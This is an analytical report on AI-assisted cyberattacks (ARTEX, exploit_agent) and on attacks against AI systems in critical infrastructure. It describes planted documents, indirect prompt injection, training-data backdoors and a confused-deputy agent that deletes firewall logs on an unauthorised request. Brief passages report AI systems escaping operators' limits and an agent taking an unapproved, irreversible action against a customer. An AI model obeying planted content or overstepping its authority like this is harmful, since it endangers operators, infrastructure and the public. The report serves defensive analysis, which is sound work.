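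The quoted passages mostly describe help with writing the tools, which is less than an agent conducting a whole attack. They mention possible consequences of exploitation, such as equipment damage or accidents, but don't describe any damage these scripts had caused. The recommended defences, taking controllers off the internet and installing updates promptly, are conventional.

Attackers can reach such equipment without AI. TechRadar also mentions a July 2026 attack on the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The attack showed signs of Iranian involvement, and the article does not connect it with AI. An increase in attacks on water systems is therefore poor evidence of AI's contribution, particularly when the article links the increase to a war between the United States and Iran.

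### Agentic offensive frameworks

Later in 2026, attackers began using software that links stages of a cyberattack together and automates them with language models. The US agency CISA calls these programs agentic offensive frameworks. Several started as tools for security professionals who test networks with the owner's permission.

The best-known example is ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework that an anonymous programmer released for free in July 2026. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that criminals and other attackers had used it since at least August, and that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The programmer denied involvement in the attacks and withdrew ARTEX in October because of the abuse. Copies and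 modified versions remained in circulation, so the withdrawal did little to protect organisations that were already targets.

No language model developer could have tested a model with ARTEX before July. The framework has no model of its own and connects to many companies' models, including Claude and GPT. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that analysts examined. The FBI attributes the popularity of one DeepSeek model family to its abilities, fairly low cost and lack of observable guardrails.

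Google published its own findings on 16 November. Its researchers had found a program called exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the program studied newly published security fixes for popular web software, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked sites that had not installed them. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

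The program connected to several leading commercial models and to others running on local machines. This resembles the arrangement that Jones and colleagues tested in 2024, but it does not show that the operator divided tasks to avoid refusals. A criminal might also use several models to save money, or to keep working after a provider closes an account. The FBI's observation about DeepSeek suggests that combining models may become less important to attackers, because someone with a capable model that rarely refuses has less need of a second one.

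### How many attacks succeeded

In one attack, on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attack enabled access to that many organisations' systems, but iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress had identified at least 162 that were compromised. iAfrica also reports that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries.

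Switzerland disclosed five attacks by AI agents in November. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии*, a Russian-language report, relays the figures from a television interview with Florian Schütz, the head of the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre. Four of the attacks succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and attackers broke into the systems of two of them. Neither break-in seriously disrupted services.

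| Campaign | Organisations attacked | Known successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | At least 9 | About 4% |
| ConnectWise customers | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% |
| Swiss cases | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The Swiss share is probably so much higher because it is based on cases that organisations reported, and they are more likely to report a break-in than a failed attempt. The other two counts include organisations that attackers tried but failed to enter. With a success rate of 4% or 7%, an attacker needs many targets, and automation makes it easy to try them.

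In South Korea, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In a separate case, a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

CISA issued its own alert on 30 November. According to MeriTalk, it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but did not say how many.

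Earlier totals are also hard to compare. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but this total includes both attacks and cases in which an AI system escaped its operators' limits. The exposed copies of ARTEX are also a poor guide, because some of the more than 1,600 control consoles that researchers had found on the internet by early November may have belonged to people doing lawful tests.

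### Whether speed and scale are all that changed

CISA's alert makes the clearest case against treating these attacks as new. CISA says the frameworks target the same vulnerabilities and "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use, but they add speed and scale. Google likewise found that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that the frameworks mostly exploit simple mistakes, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

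If this is right, most of the defences are familiar too. An organisation that closes unnecessary connections to the internet, installs fixes promptly and requires strong authentication will stop many of these attacks, whether a person or an agent carries them out.

AI agents can change who suffers an attack by making attacks faster and cheaper. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. In his view, agents are cheap enough to examine an ordinary organisation's old websites and custom software closely, so being small or unusual no longer protects it.

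A simple calculation shows how this works. An attack for profit makes sense only if

value of the target > cost of the attempt / chance of success.

If a skilled intruder spends $2,000 worth of time on each target and succeeds once in 20 attempts, only targets worth more than $40,000 are worth attacking. An agent that costs $20 per target and succeeds once in 50 attempts lowers that threshold to $1,000. A dental practice with $5,000 worth of data then becomes worth attacking, even though the agent is less skilled than the person and uses no new technique. These numbers are invented, but the FBI reports that ARTEX is particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services.

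Speed can matter in a similar way. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline still takes an hour. The organisation has time to make that decision if an intruder needs two days to reach valuable data, but not if the intruder completes the same steps in 40 minutes. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign in which attackers used agents to break into a cloud resource and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials, all in less than six hours.

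If attacks usually begin a month after a security fix is released, a company that installs fixes within two weeks is safe from them. If they begin after one day, the same company is exposed for up to 13 days. According to iXBT, government agencies now recommend installing critical updates within 24 hours, which may be difficult for a plant that cannot stop its equipment at short notice.

These arguments are compatible with CISA's statement, in which CISA says that the frameworks lead attackers to target more organisations and try a wider variety of routes. The evidence supports CISA's view that the methods are unchanged, but it does not show that the risk is therefore largely unchanged, and CISA does not claim this.

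The finding that methods have not changed is also uncertain, because it comes from attacks that defenders noticed. Current frameworks are easy to notice because they generate a lot of traffic, and a quieter attack with a new technique would be less likely to appear in the evidence. In Google's data, attackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI might be helping attackers find new flaws, but one month is a short period and the count does not show how attackers found the flaws.

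In October, hundreds of supposed exploits for two newly repaired flaws appeared online, but they did not work. Security researchers had to check each one, so even useless output from language models took up defenders' time.

Many of the companies that supply this evidence sell defences against the attacks they describe. For example, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) briefly summarizes the November findings and promotes Google's AI security product. CISA and the British agency have no product to sell, and they reach the same conclusion as Google about methods.

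### Could developers have seen it coming?

Developers could have measured much of the change in speed before release. They can put an agent into a copy of a company's network and record how long it takes to reach a protected file and how much the computing costs. The test needs good supporting software, as the CyberSecEval 2 results showed. ARTEX did not exist before July 2026, but the congressional testimony in June already described attackers using a comparable framework, so testers could have used that kind of software as a stand-in.

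The scale of misuse is much harder to test, because it depends on how many people decide to attack, which tools they share, how many organisations have left old systems exposed, and how quickly those organisations respond. A developer can measure that an attempt costs $20, but not how many people will make one.

Experts who tracked real attacks also found the timing hard to judge. In March 2026, Google's incident-response unit Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* contrasts this with Google's findings eight months later. The two statements cover different periods, so Mandiant was not necessarily wrong about 2025. Google predicted that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity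 Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

People therefore foresaw the general kind of misuse, but were uncertain how much of it there would be, how soon it would happen, and whom it would target. The phrase "unexpected misuse", which O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023, fits these attacks only in that sense.

Even with an accurate forecast of misuse, a single developer might not know what to do. If six companies have models that are equally useful to attackers, each can correctly conclude that withholding its own would change little, because attackers would use one of the other five. Yet the six models together would make attacks easier. A test of one model's additional risk cannot detect this combined effect, for much the same reason that it cannot detect what two models do in combination.

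### A simulation of attack planning

The security company Frenos tried to measure how well models can plan attacks on infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. Three leading commercial models produced what Frenos counted as workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best non-American open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%.

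These figures come from Frenos, a security company that did not name the models, so other researchers cannot check its ranking. Frenos gave the models information about the targets and used simulated environments. It acknowledges that the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Either fault might make a plan fail at once in a real plant. The study did not show that a model could find a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

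The results are also somewhat at odds with the FBI's account that attackers who use ARTEX mostly choose inexpensive Chinese models. This may be because the attacks seen so far exploit simple mistakes and need little planning, so price and a low rate of refusal matter more than skill. In Monterrey, the attacker used leading commercial models and still failed to reach the control systems. The gap that Frenos measured would become more important if better planning eventually made such attempts succeed, but Frenos's simulation cannot show whether that will happen.

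### Stolen access to models

Some attackers use leading models without opening an account. Mandiant responded to several incidents in 2026 in which intruders broke into a company's cloud systems and used its paid access to language models. Fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. Underground shops resell this kind of stolen access.

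Amazon recorded a related pattern on decoy systems it had set up to attract attackers. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, agents searched for credentials to commercial AI models, and attackers used stolen credentials to pay for further searches. Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was responsible, and it could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

Stolen credentials affect any threat model that assumes attackers will appear as customers. A developer may check the identity of new customers and watch new accounts closely, but an attacker using stolen credentials looks like an established business. Blocking the account also cuts off that business, whose own staff may have done nothing unusual.

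## Attacks on AI systems built into critical infrastructure

In Monterrey, an attacker used commercial AI models to look for a route to a utility's water systems. If a utility has installed an AI system, an attacker may also be able to cause damage by misleading that system or misusing its access. The possible damage depends largely on what the operator allows the system to do.

### Where operators use AI

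Most AI in infrastructure makes forecasts or looks for faults. Electricity companies forecast demand to schedule enough generation, and search sensor data for signs that a transformer or turbine is wearing out. Water companies forecast demand and look for leaks. Cities use software to plan traffic-light timing, and hospitals use it to read scans and plan staffing. Many of these systems are statistical models trained for one task, although language models are increasingly common. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from the Texas grid operator, describes both forecasting and tools that give control-room staff recommendations in real time.

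Surveys suggest that such uses are widespread in the energy industry. According to L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand, and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and equipment monitoring. T&D World's article *Deloitte* reports that every utility Deloitte surveyed was piloting or deploying traditional AI, and 68% were piloting or deploying generative AI. In a survey by S&P Global, 35% of energy and utility companies said generative AI was "fully integrated" across the organisation, and 27% said the same of agentic AI.

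These percentages do not show how many AI systems can operate equipment. Deloitte's total includes pilots, and a company could call its agents fully integrated if every department used them for paperwork. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that AI is spreading in forecasting and planning, but that its use in real-time autonomous control remains limited. The percentages also cannot be applied to water, transport or health, where equipment and rules differ.

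The California ISO, which runs most of California's electricity grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, uses AI daily to analyse outage requests. Power companies submit these requests for permission to take a generator or a line out of service. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's 2026 account of an industry panel, reports that the California ISO receives more than 700 new requests a day and that reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, AI agents now analyse more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures and monitor for emerging problems, while human reviewers still make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with the California ISO, and his article does not report how often the system misses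 a problem.

### Advice and control

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges its equipment in levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, the controllers that run them at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA's 2025 guidance on operational technology places language models mainly at the business levels and predictive models at the lower ones. Some modern controllers at level 1, directly above the sensors and motors, run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads.

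CISA and its partner agencies distinguish passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. They advise operators to limit active control without human involvement, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in critical infrastructure.

A system that only gives advice can contribute to physical damage, particularly by leaving something out. In a hypothetical example, reviewers have 40 hours to check 700 outage requests, and their software flags 70 as risky. If they spend half an hour on each flagged request, they have five hours left for the other 630, or less than 30 seconds each. An attacker who keeps a dangerous request from being flagged therefore removes most of the human review of that request, even though a person still approves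 it.

Conversely, a system that acts on equipment may be fairly safe if it can do very little. A controller that can vary a pump's speed by only 5% can do less damage than an assistant whose advice staff routinely follow. Fixed limits matter most for fast equipment, because a controller that reacts in a fraction of a second cannot wait for human approval.

### False readings and corrupted training data

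An attacker can mislead an AI system by changing the data it receives, without altering the model. Suppose a water company's software fills a storage tank when electricity is cheap. If someone falsifies the water-level reading so that the tank appears nearly empty, the software keeps the pump running until the tank overflows.

A mechanical float switch that cuts the pump's power when the water reaches the top would prevent an overflow, however wrong the model was. Operators can also compare measurements. If 200 cubic metres more water enters than leaves a 1,000-cubic-metre tank each hour, the level should rise by a fifth of the tank's height every hour. If the level reading stays flat, either it or a flow meter is wrong. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors and even their own senses. But two sensors on the same compromised network might both give false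 readings, so a switch with no network connection offers stronger protection.

False data can also affect a model when its developer trains or updates it. CISA recommends refining models continuously with new data from the plant, but each update gives an attacker another chance to corrupt what the model learns. Thapa and colleagues warn of backdoors, hidden faults that appear only under conditions the attacker has chosen. A model with a backdoor may pass validation tests if the test data does not include those conditions, though the float switch would still work because it does not depend on the model.

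### Planted documents

Assistants that look up procedures and maintenance records are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, but a false fact can do similar damage without any hidden instruction. Suppose an attacker plants a forged supplier notice that overstates a transformer's safe operating temperature by 20 degrees. When the transformer begins to overheat, the assistant cites the notice and tells staff they don't need to reduce the load.

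A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing suspicious, because the notice contains only a wrong number. Citations, such as those the California ISO's assistant provides, let staff check the source document, but they might also make a good forgery more convincing. It is safer to restrict who can add documents, record where each one came from, and require an engineer to approve any change to a safety limit.

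If these measures fail, a protective relay can still save the transformer from serious damage. This independent device disconnects overheating or overloaded equipment, though customers may lose power as a result.

### Suppliers and updates

An operator may buy an AI system that depends on a model from one company, software from another and a cloud service from a third. An attacker who compromises any of these suppliers may reach many operators. For example, a corrupted update to traffic-planning software could give several cities bad signal timings and delay their ambulances. Signal cabinets commonly contain a separate monitor that prevents conflicting green lights, so the update would probably cause congestion rather than send crossing traffic into a junction at the same time.

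CISA advises operators to require suppliers to list their products' software components and explain where their models run. Suppliers should also warn customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. CISA also wants operators to be able to disable AI features, and to ask whether products can work without continuous internet access. A small utility may struggle to get these terms from a large supplier.

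Digital signatures let an operator check that an update came from the supplier and that nobody altered it on the way. But an attacker inside the supplier's systems may be able to give a harmful update a valid signature. Thapa and colleagues note that checks on origin and integrity do not prove that a system behaves safely, and that tools for listing the components of AI systems are still immature. An operator can limit the damage by trying each update on a small part of the system first and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

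### Excessive permissions

An AI agent with broad permissions can use its normal access to carry out an attacker's request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee has no authority to order the deletion. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

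In a hospital, an agent that schedules building maintenance might also have permission to switch equipment off. A false work order could then lead it to turn off a refrigerator full of medicines. The hospital could prevent this by letting the agent schedule work but not operate equipment. An independent temperature alarm would give staff a chance to save the medicines if someone had set the permissions too broadly.

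The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends checking an agent's authority each time it acts, not only at start-up. CISA prefers that the plant send data out to an AI system that has no standing access back in. An attacker who takes over such a system can still give staff bad advice but cannot use it to send commands to the pumps. The operator gives up some automation because people must carry out the recommendations.

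### An attack on a grid operator's assistant

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid scenario that combines several of these weaknesses. An AI assistant helps staff investigate incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. It retrieves engineering manuals, incident records, notes on the network's layout and supplier notices. An attacker compromises one of these sources or a model update, and a tired employee accepts the assistant's unsafe advice.

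Later, when the network is under strain, the assistant recommends an unsafe diagnostic or switching action. The operator may accept it because they have little time, incomplete information and too many alerts. The action might change protection settings or assumptions about how much power each station will supply, and so put more stress on neighbouring systems.

An unsafe action can look safe. Suppose four identical lines share a load of 300 megawatts, so each carries 75, and each can safely carry 110. The assistant recommends taking one out of service for inspection. The other three then carry 100 megawatts each, and the operator sees no overload. But if a storm disables another line, the last two will have to carry 150 each, more than they can safely carry. Before the inspection, the network could have lost any one line safely.

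Grid operators use software that would detect this danger by simulating the loss of each line in turn. Khuhro reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a design in which AI agents run such an analysis on their own recommendations. The check works only if the description of the network is accurate. If the attacker has also added a non-existent fifth line to that description, the software will calculate that the network can lose another line without overloading the rest.

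### Five dimensions of risk

Thapa and colleagues use the scenario to illustrate five dimensions of risk. A label such as "prompt injection" describes how the false information gets in, but not why the operator accepts it or why the consequences spread.

| Dimension | What it covers | In the grid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders | AI helps the attacker tailor the deception to this operator |
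| Infiltration pathways | Ways in through data, models and suppliers | False information enters through a document source or an update |
| Cross-system propagation | The spread of failures between systems | Other tools reuse the information, and neighbouring systems come under stress |
| Control authority | Who really controls the outcome | A person approves the action without enough time to judge it |
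| Response capacity | The ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure | Staff diagnose the problem slowly, and nobody is sure whether the supplier or the operator should act |

Defenders can use the framework to find several places to interrupt an attack. A company that cannot check every document might still require a second analysis before switching a line, or stop other tools from automatically reusing the assistant's conclusions.

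It also changes what a company should measure. Researchers often report how accurately or quickly software detects an attack, but Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the start of the unsafe behaviour to its containment. If software raises an alert in five seconds, staff might still need ten minutes to confirm it, 15 to reach a manager, five to get a decision and ten to carry it out. Doubling the software's speed would save less than three seconds, while authorising the operator on duty to switch off the assistant could save the 20 minutes spent reaching a manager and getting a decision.

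The evidence for the five dimensions is uneven. Of the 226 sources they retained, Thapa and colleagues assigned 157 to capability emergence and only 23 to cross-system propagation, the spread of failures between systems. Some sources counted under more than one dimension. These counts reflect published research, not how often attacks happen. Evidence is thinnest for cross-system propagation, which is also the part of the scenario that could do the most harm. Thapa and colleagues chose the five dimensions before sorting the sources, and they acknowledge that they may have missed risks that fit none of them.

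### Why a live plant is hard to test

Many plants cannot stop for a test. Suppose a plant closes for one week a year and each test on its real equipment takes four hours. Even if engineers tested day and night and did no maintenance, they could complete only 42 tests. If none of the 42 found a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 7%, by the rule of three. The results also might not apply to normal operation, because a closed plant lacks the flows, pressures and workload of a busy day.

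Old equipment also makes testing harder. If a manufacturer no longer sells a controller, engineers may be unable to buy a spare to test on, and experimenting on the only one they have risks an outage. Older devices often lack the standard data formats that AI systems need, so engineers build connections that exist at only one site. A supplier that tests its product elsewhere will not have tested those connections.

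The operator often cannot examine the supplier's model either. The operator can see the model's answers but may have no access to the training data or software behind them, and may get no warning of updates that make its test results out of date.

Simulators avoid the risk to the plant, but one that reproduces the pumps accurately may still leave out the neighbouring company that depends on them. Thapa and colleagues note that research testbeds usually model a system with clear boundaries, while real infrastructure depends on other sectors and shared AI components.

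CISA recommends starting with simple tests and moving to more realistic ones, including "hardware in the loop" tests, in which engineers connect real controllers to a simulated process. The controllers respond as they would in service, but their mistakes affect only the simulation. Operators should test the AI system in the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere.

A grid company could reproduce much of the scenario by placing a forged notice in a copy of the assistant's document library and asking real operators to work through a difficult evening in a training simulator. If they accepted the unsafe advice, the company would have found the weakness before an attacker did. It would still not know how neighbouring grid companies would respond, what future updates would change, or what a real attacker would write.

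### The case for testing before release

Disruption to infrastructure is in one respect easier to test for than a diffuse social harm, because engineers can agree on whether a tank overflowed or a power line carried more than its limit. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a chatbot had weakened public debate, and that effect might take years to appear. A developer may therefore learn more from simulating a power cut than from simulating an election.

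Many experts also expect testing before release to help. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists about 27 safety measures and four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors. Depending on the risk, 70–86% agreed that risk assessments before deployment would be effective, and 62–87% agreed that independent audits of models before deployment would be.

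The survey measured expert opinion rather than results, and it asked respondents to assume that the law required the measures and that competent regulators oversaw them. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry. The questions also concerned what developers of general-purpose models should do. An audit might show that a model often follows planted instructions, but the auditor would not know which water company will later connect the model to a pump. The same experts supported reporting incidents and sharing security information even more strongly, at 70–91%, so their confidence in testing does not imply that they expected it to find everything.

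### Attacks with physical effects

Public evidence does not reliably show how many attacks on AI components have had physical effects. Neither the 2025 guidance from CISA nor the 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate cites a case, and Thapa and colleagues' grid scenario is hypothetical. The Monterrey attacker used AI only as a tool, and the published account of the Minnesota attack does not link it to AI.

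Even if no cases were public, such attacks could still have happened. Suppose investigators recognise and publish one in five attacks. If three had occurred, the chance of seeing no public case would be 51%. With ten attacks it would fall to 11%, and with 30 to about one in 800. An absence of public cases would therefore be good evidence against frequent attacks but weak evidence against a handful.

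The true chance that an attack is publicly reported is unknown and could be much lower. A falsified reading can look like a sensor fault. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs may appear legitimate. Investigators who find that an operator approved a bad decision may blame the operator without asking why the assistant recommended it. Companies may also keep an attack secret for security or commercial reasons.

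A low number of attacks would also be unsurprising while few AI systems control equipment directly. It would be weak evidence about the risk once operators give such systems more authority.

### The joint guidance of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance with four principles for AI in operational technology. Operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for a particular task, assign clear responsibility for it and test it, and build in oversight and ways for it to fail safely. This includes listing every AI component, recording its inputs and outputs, setting limits beyond which the plant returns to conventional control, and covering AI failures in emergency plans. Staff should also keep the skills to run equipment manually.

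In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published guidance advising organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They suggest asking whether a repetitive process is necessary before automating it. They also advise requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and they say the people who design or run the system should decide which actions those are, rather than the agent.

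This advice is stricter than the practice the agencies describe. They write that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence. An agent that reviews outage requests might count as low-risk because it only advises, or as high-risk because a missed problem could contribute to a power cut. Operators will have to decide which category applies, and they have a commercial reason to choose the lower one.

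Both documents rely more on established engineering practice and expert judgement than on measurements of AI systems in use. That is a reasonable basis for advice such as limiting permissions and keeping independent safety devices, because this advice does not depend on how a particular model works. It gives less support to newer proposals, such as having several agents check one another, since agents built on the same model may make the same mistake. CISA says it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate for operational technology.

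In the fictional worked example in CISA's guidance, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance, with a target of 25% less downtime. The example lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early. It does not mention that the AI could wrongly report a failing generator as healthy, which is the error an attacker would probably prefer. Several companies that contributed to the guidance sell security products, but most of its advice does not require buying any.

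In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. The case illustrates why the agencies want people to approve irreversible actions, although it did not involve an attacker or critical infrastructure.

Both documents are voluntary, and neither ranks its recommendations by how much risk they would remove. A small water company cannot introduce dozens of controls at once. It would probably do best to start with physical limits that work without the AI system and a network that gives the system no route to the pumps, because both protect against many kinds of attack. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that current evaluations of agents only partly reproduce real conditions, so a company that adopts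 the more complex controls may struggle to tell whether they work.

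## How one failure spreads through connected infrastructure

A float switch or a protective relay can protect one plant's equipment, but it cannot restore the service that neighbouring systems rely on. A cascade is a failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it. In a common-mode failure, several supposedly independent systems fail from a shared cause, so a backup may stop working at the same time as the system it backs up.

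### Dependencies and time to repair

Infrastructure systems can depend on one another physically, through data or through a shared supplier. A pumping station needs electricity from a substation. The power company may schedule its generators using the water company's forecast of how much it will pump, and both companies may rent computers from the same cloud provider. Thapa and colleagues note that shared software, common models and reused data can carry failures along routes that models of physical dependencies omit.

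Whether a failure spreads often depends on how long people have to repair it. Suppose a pumping station loses power while the town's storage tank holds eight hours of water. If a crew restores the power in five hours, the town doesn't run out. The utility then buys software that saves money by letting the tank run lower, sometimes to only three hours of water. The same power cut at one of those times would leave the town without water for two hours, even though the substation and the pumps are as reliable as before.

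When one system depends on another's data, there is often no buffer, such as a storage tank, to delay a failure. A program can act on a wrong forecast within a second, before anyone has read it. If a failure has to pass through five systems to cause serious harm, and staff have a 90% chance of stopping it at each one, it will get through all five about once in 100,000 times. If faster automation cuts that chance to 20%, the failure will get through about one time in three. Operators can add time, for example by holding an automatic action for a few minutes, but this also slows their response to real emergencies.

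### When two networks depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models how failures pass back and forth between two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station is paired with one computer, and each needs the other to work. Within each network, random links connect the nodes (the stations or computers). A node works only while its partner works and it remains connected to the main body of its own network.

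The cascade begins when a random share of power stations fails, which also disables their computers. Some of the remaining stations lose their connection to the rest of the grid and stop working, and so do their computers. These losses cut more computers off from their network, and their power stations fail in turn. The cascade continues until no more stations or computers fail, or none are left.

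The main result is that two networks that depend on each other collapse after much less damage than either could survive alone. In one type of random network, a single network keeps a connected core as long as the surviving nodes have more than one link on average, while an interdependent pair needs just under 2.5 links. If nodes start with an average of four links, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before the core disappears, but the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

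*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, explains that the core of an isolated network shrinks gradually, while interdependent networks can collapse abruptly. With four links per node, Buldyrev and colleagues' equations predict that an initial loss of 38% of nodes leaves about 37% working once the cascade ends, and an initial loss of 40% leaves none.

The cascade after a 40% loss takes about 15 stages. The share of working nodes falls from 60% to 53% in the first stage and reaches 33% after the sixth. Around the eighth, each stage removes less than 1.5% of all nodes, so an operator might think the worst was over. The losses then accelerate, and the last 11% of nodes fail in a single stage. The model doesn't specify how long a stage lasts or include repairs. If each stage took an hour, staff would have more than half a day to restore some connections, but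 if each took a second, they would have too little time to respond.

Hubs, the nodes with many links, help a single network survive random failures because they hold it together, but they can make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails. Also, if the average number of links stays the same, a network with more hubs must have more nodes with few links, which are easy to cut off.

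The model's exact thresholds don't apply to a real power grid, because the grid's links are not random, many telephone exchanges have batteries, and an isolated area with its own generators may keep running. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with almost the same title, also covers networks that are only partly interdependent. But the model is still a good reason to doubt any estimate of resilience based on studying each network alone.

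### Backups that fail together

A common-mode failure can defeat a backup without any cascade. Suppose an operator has three redundant systems, each of which fails with probability p when needed, and a share b of those failures has a cause common to all three. Under the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use for this problem, the chance that all three fail is

bp + ((1 − b)p)³.

The term bp is the chance of a shared failure, and the rest is the chance that each system fails separately for its own reason. If each system fails 1% of the time (p = 0.01), the results are as follows.

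| Share of failures common to all (b) | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.0001 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of failures affect all three systems, the risk of all three failing together is about a thousand times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding a fourth system of the same kind would barely reduce that risk, because a shared failure would disable the fourth too. Halving b, the fraction of failures that are shared, would nearly halve the risk.

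The risk doubles if even one failure in 10,000 is shared. By the rule of three, an operator would have to observe 30,000 failures, none of them shared, to show that the shared fraction b is below that level. At one failure per 100 uses, this would take about three million tests. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with independently written software.

The formula is also a simplification, because a shared cause might disable only two of the three systems, and b may rise during a storm or another emergency. An attacker who knows which component the systems share can cause the shared failure on purpose, so a value of b estimated from accidents may be far too low for attacks.

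In a control room, a shared component may be hard to see. An operator could buy an assistant, an alarm filter and a forecasting tool from three companies that all use the same language model. If the companies use different models, those models may still run in the same cloud.

The value of b depends on the kind of failure. It is close to 1 if the model's provider goes offline, because every product that uses the model stops. It is much lower for errors caused by an outdated maintenance document, since other companies don't have that document. An operator can therefore describe two products as independent only with respect to particular causes of failure.

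### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Checking one model with another company's model helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and their separate test scores do not show whether they do. In an invented example, two models each mislabel 10% of a utility's alarms. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same alarm 1% of the time, and the second model will correctly label 90% of the alarms the first gets wrong. If they struggle with the same difficult alarms and both mislabel 6% of all alarms, the second will correctly label only 40% of the alarms the first gets wrong, although each model still scores 90% on its own.

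It also matters whether the models give the same wrong answer. An operator who sees them disagree at least knows that something needs checking, but may treat a wrong label as confirmed if they agree. Suppose each alarm has five possible labels, four of them wrong. If both models choose a wrong label at random, they will choose the same one a quarter of the time. With independent errors, they would therefore agree on a wrong label for 0.25% of alarms. If they were instead wrong together on 6% of alarms and chose the same label in 70% of those cases, they would agree on a wrong label for 4.2% of alarms, about 17 times as many.

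Two models from different companies may make some of the same errors, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and an operator may give both models the same documents. In AI Village, for example, agents from different companies all trusted the same empty file.

An operator can measure shared errors by running both models on its own past alarms and comparing their answers alarm by alarm. Results from exam questions might not apply, because models that make the same mistakes in chemistry could make different ones in a control room. The comparison should include unusual alarms, where a second opinion matters most, although the operator may have few of them on record.

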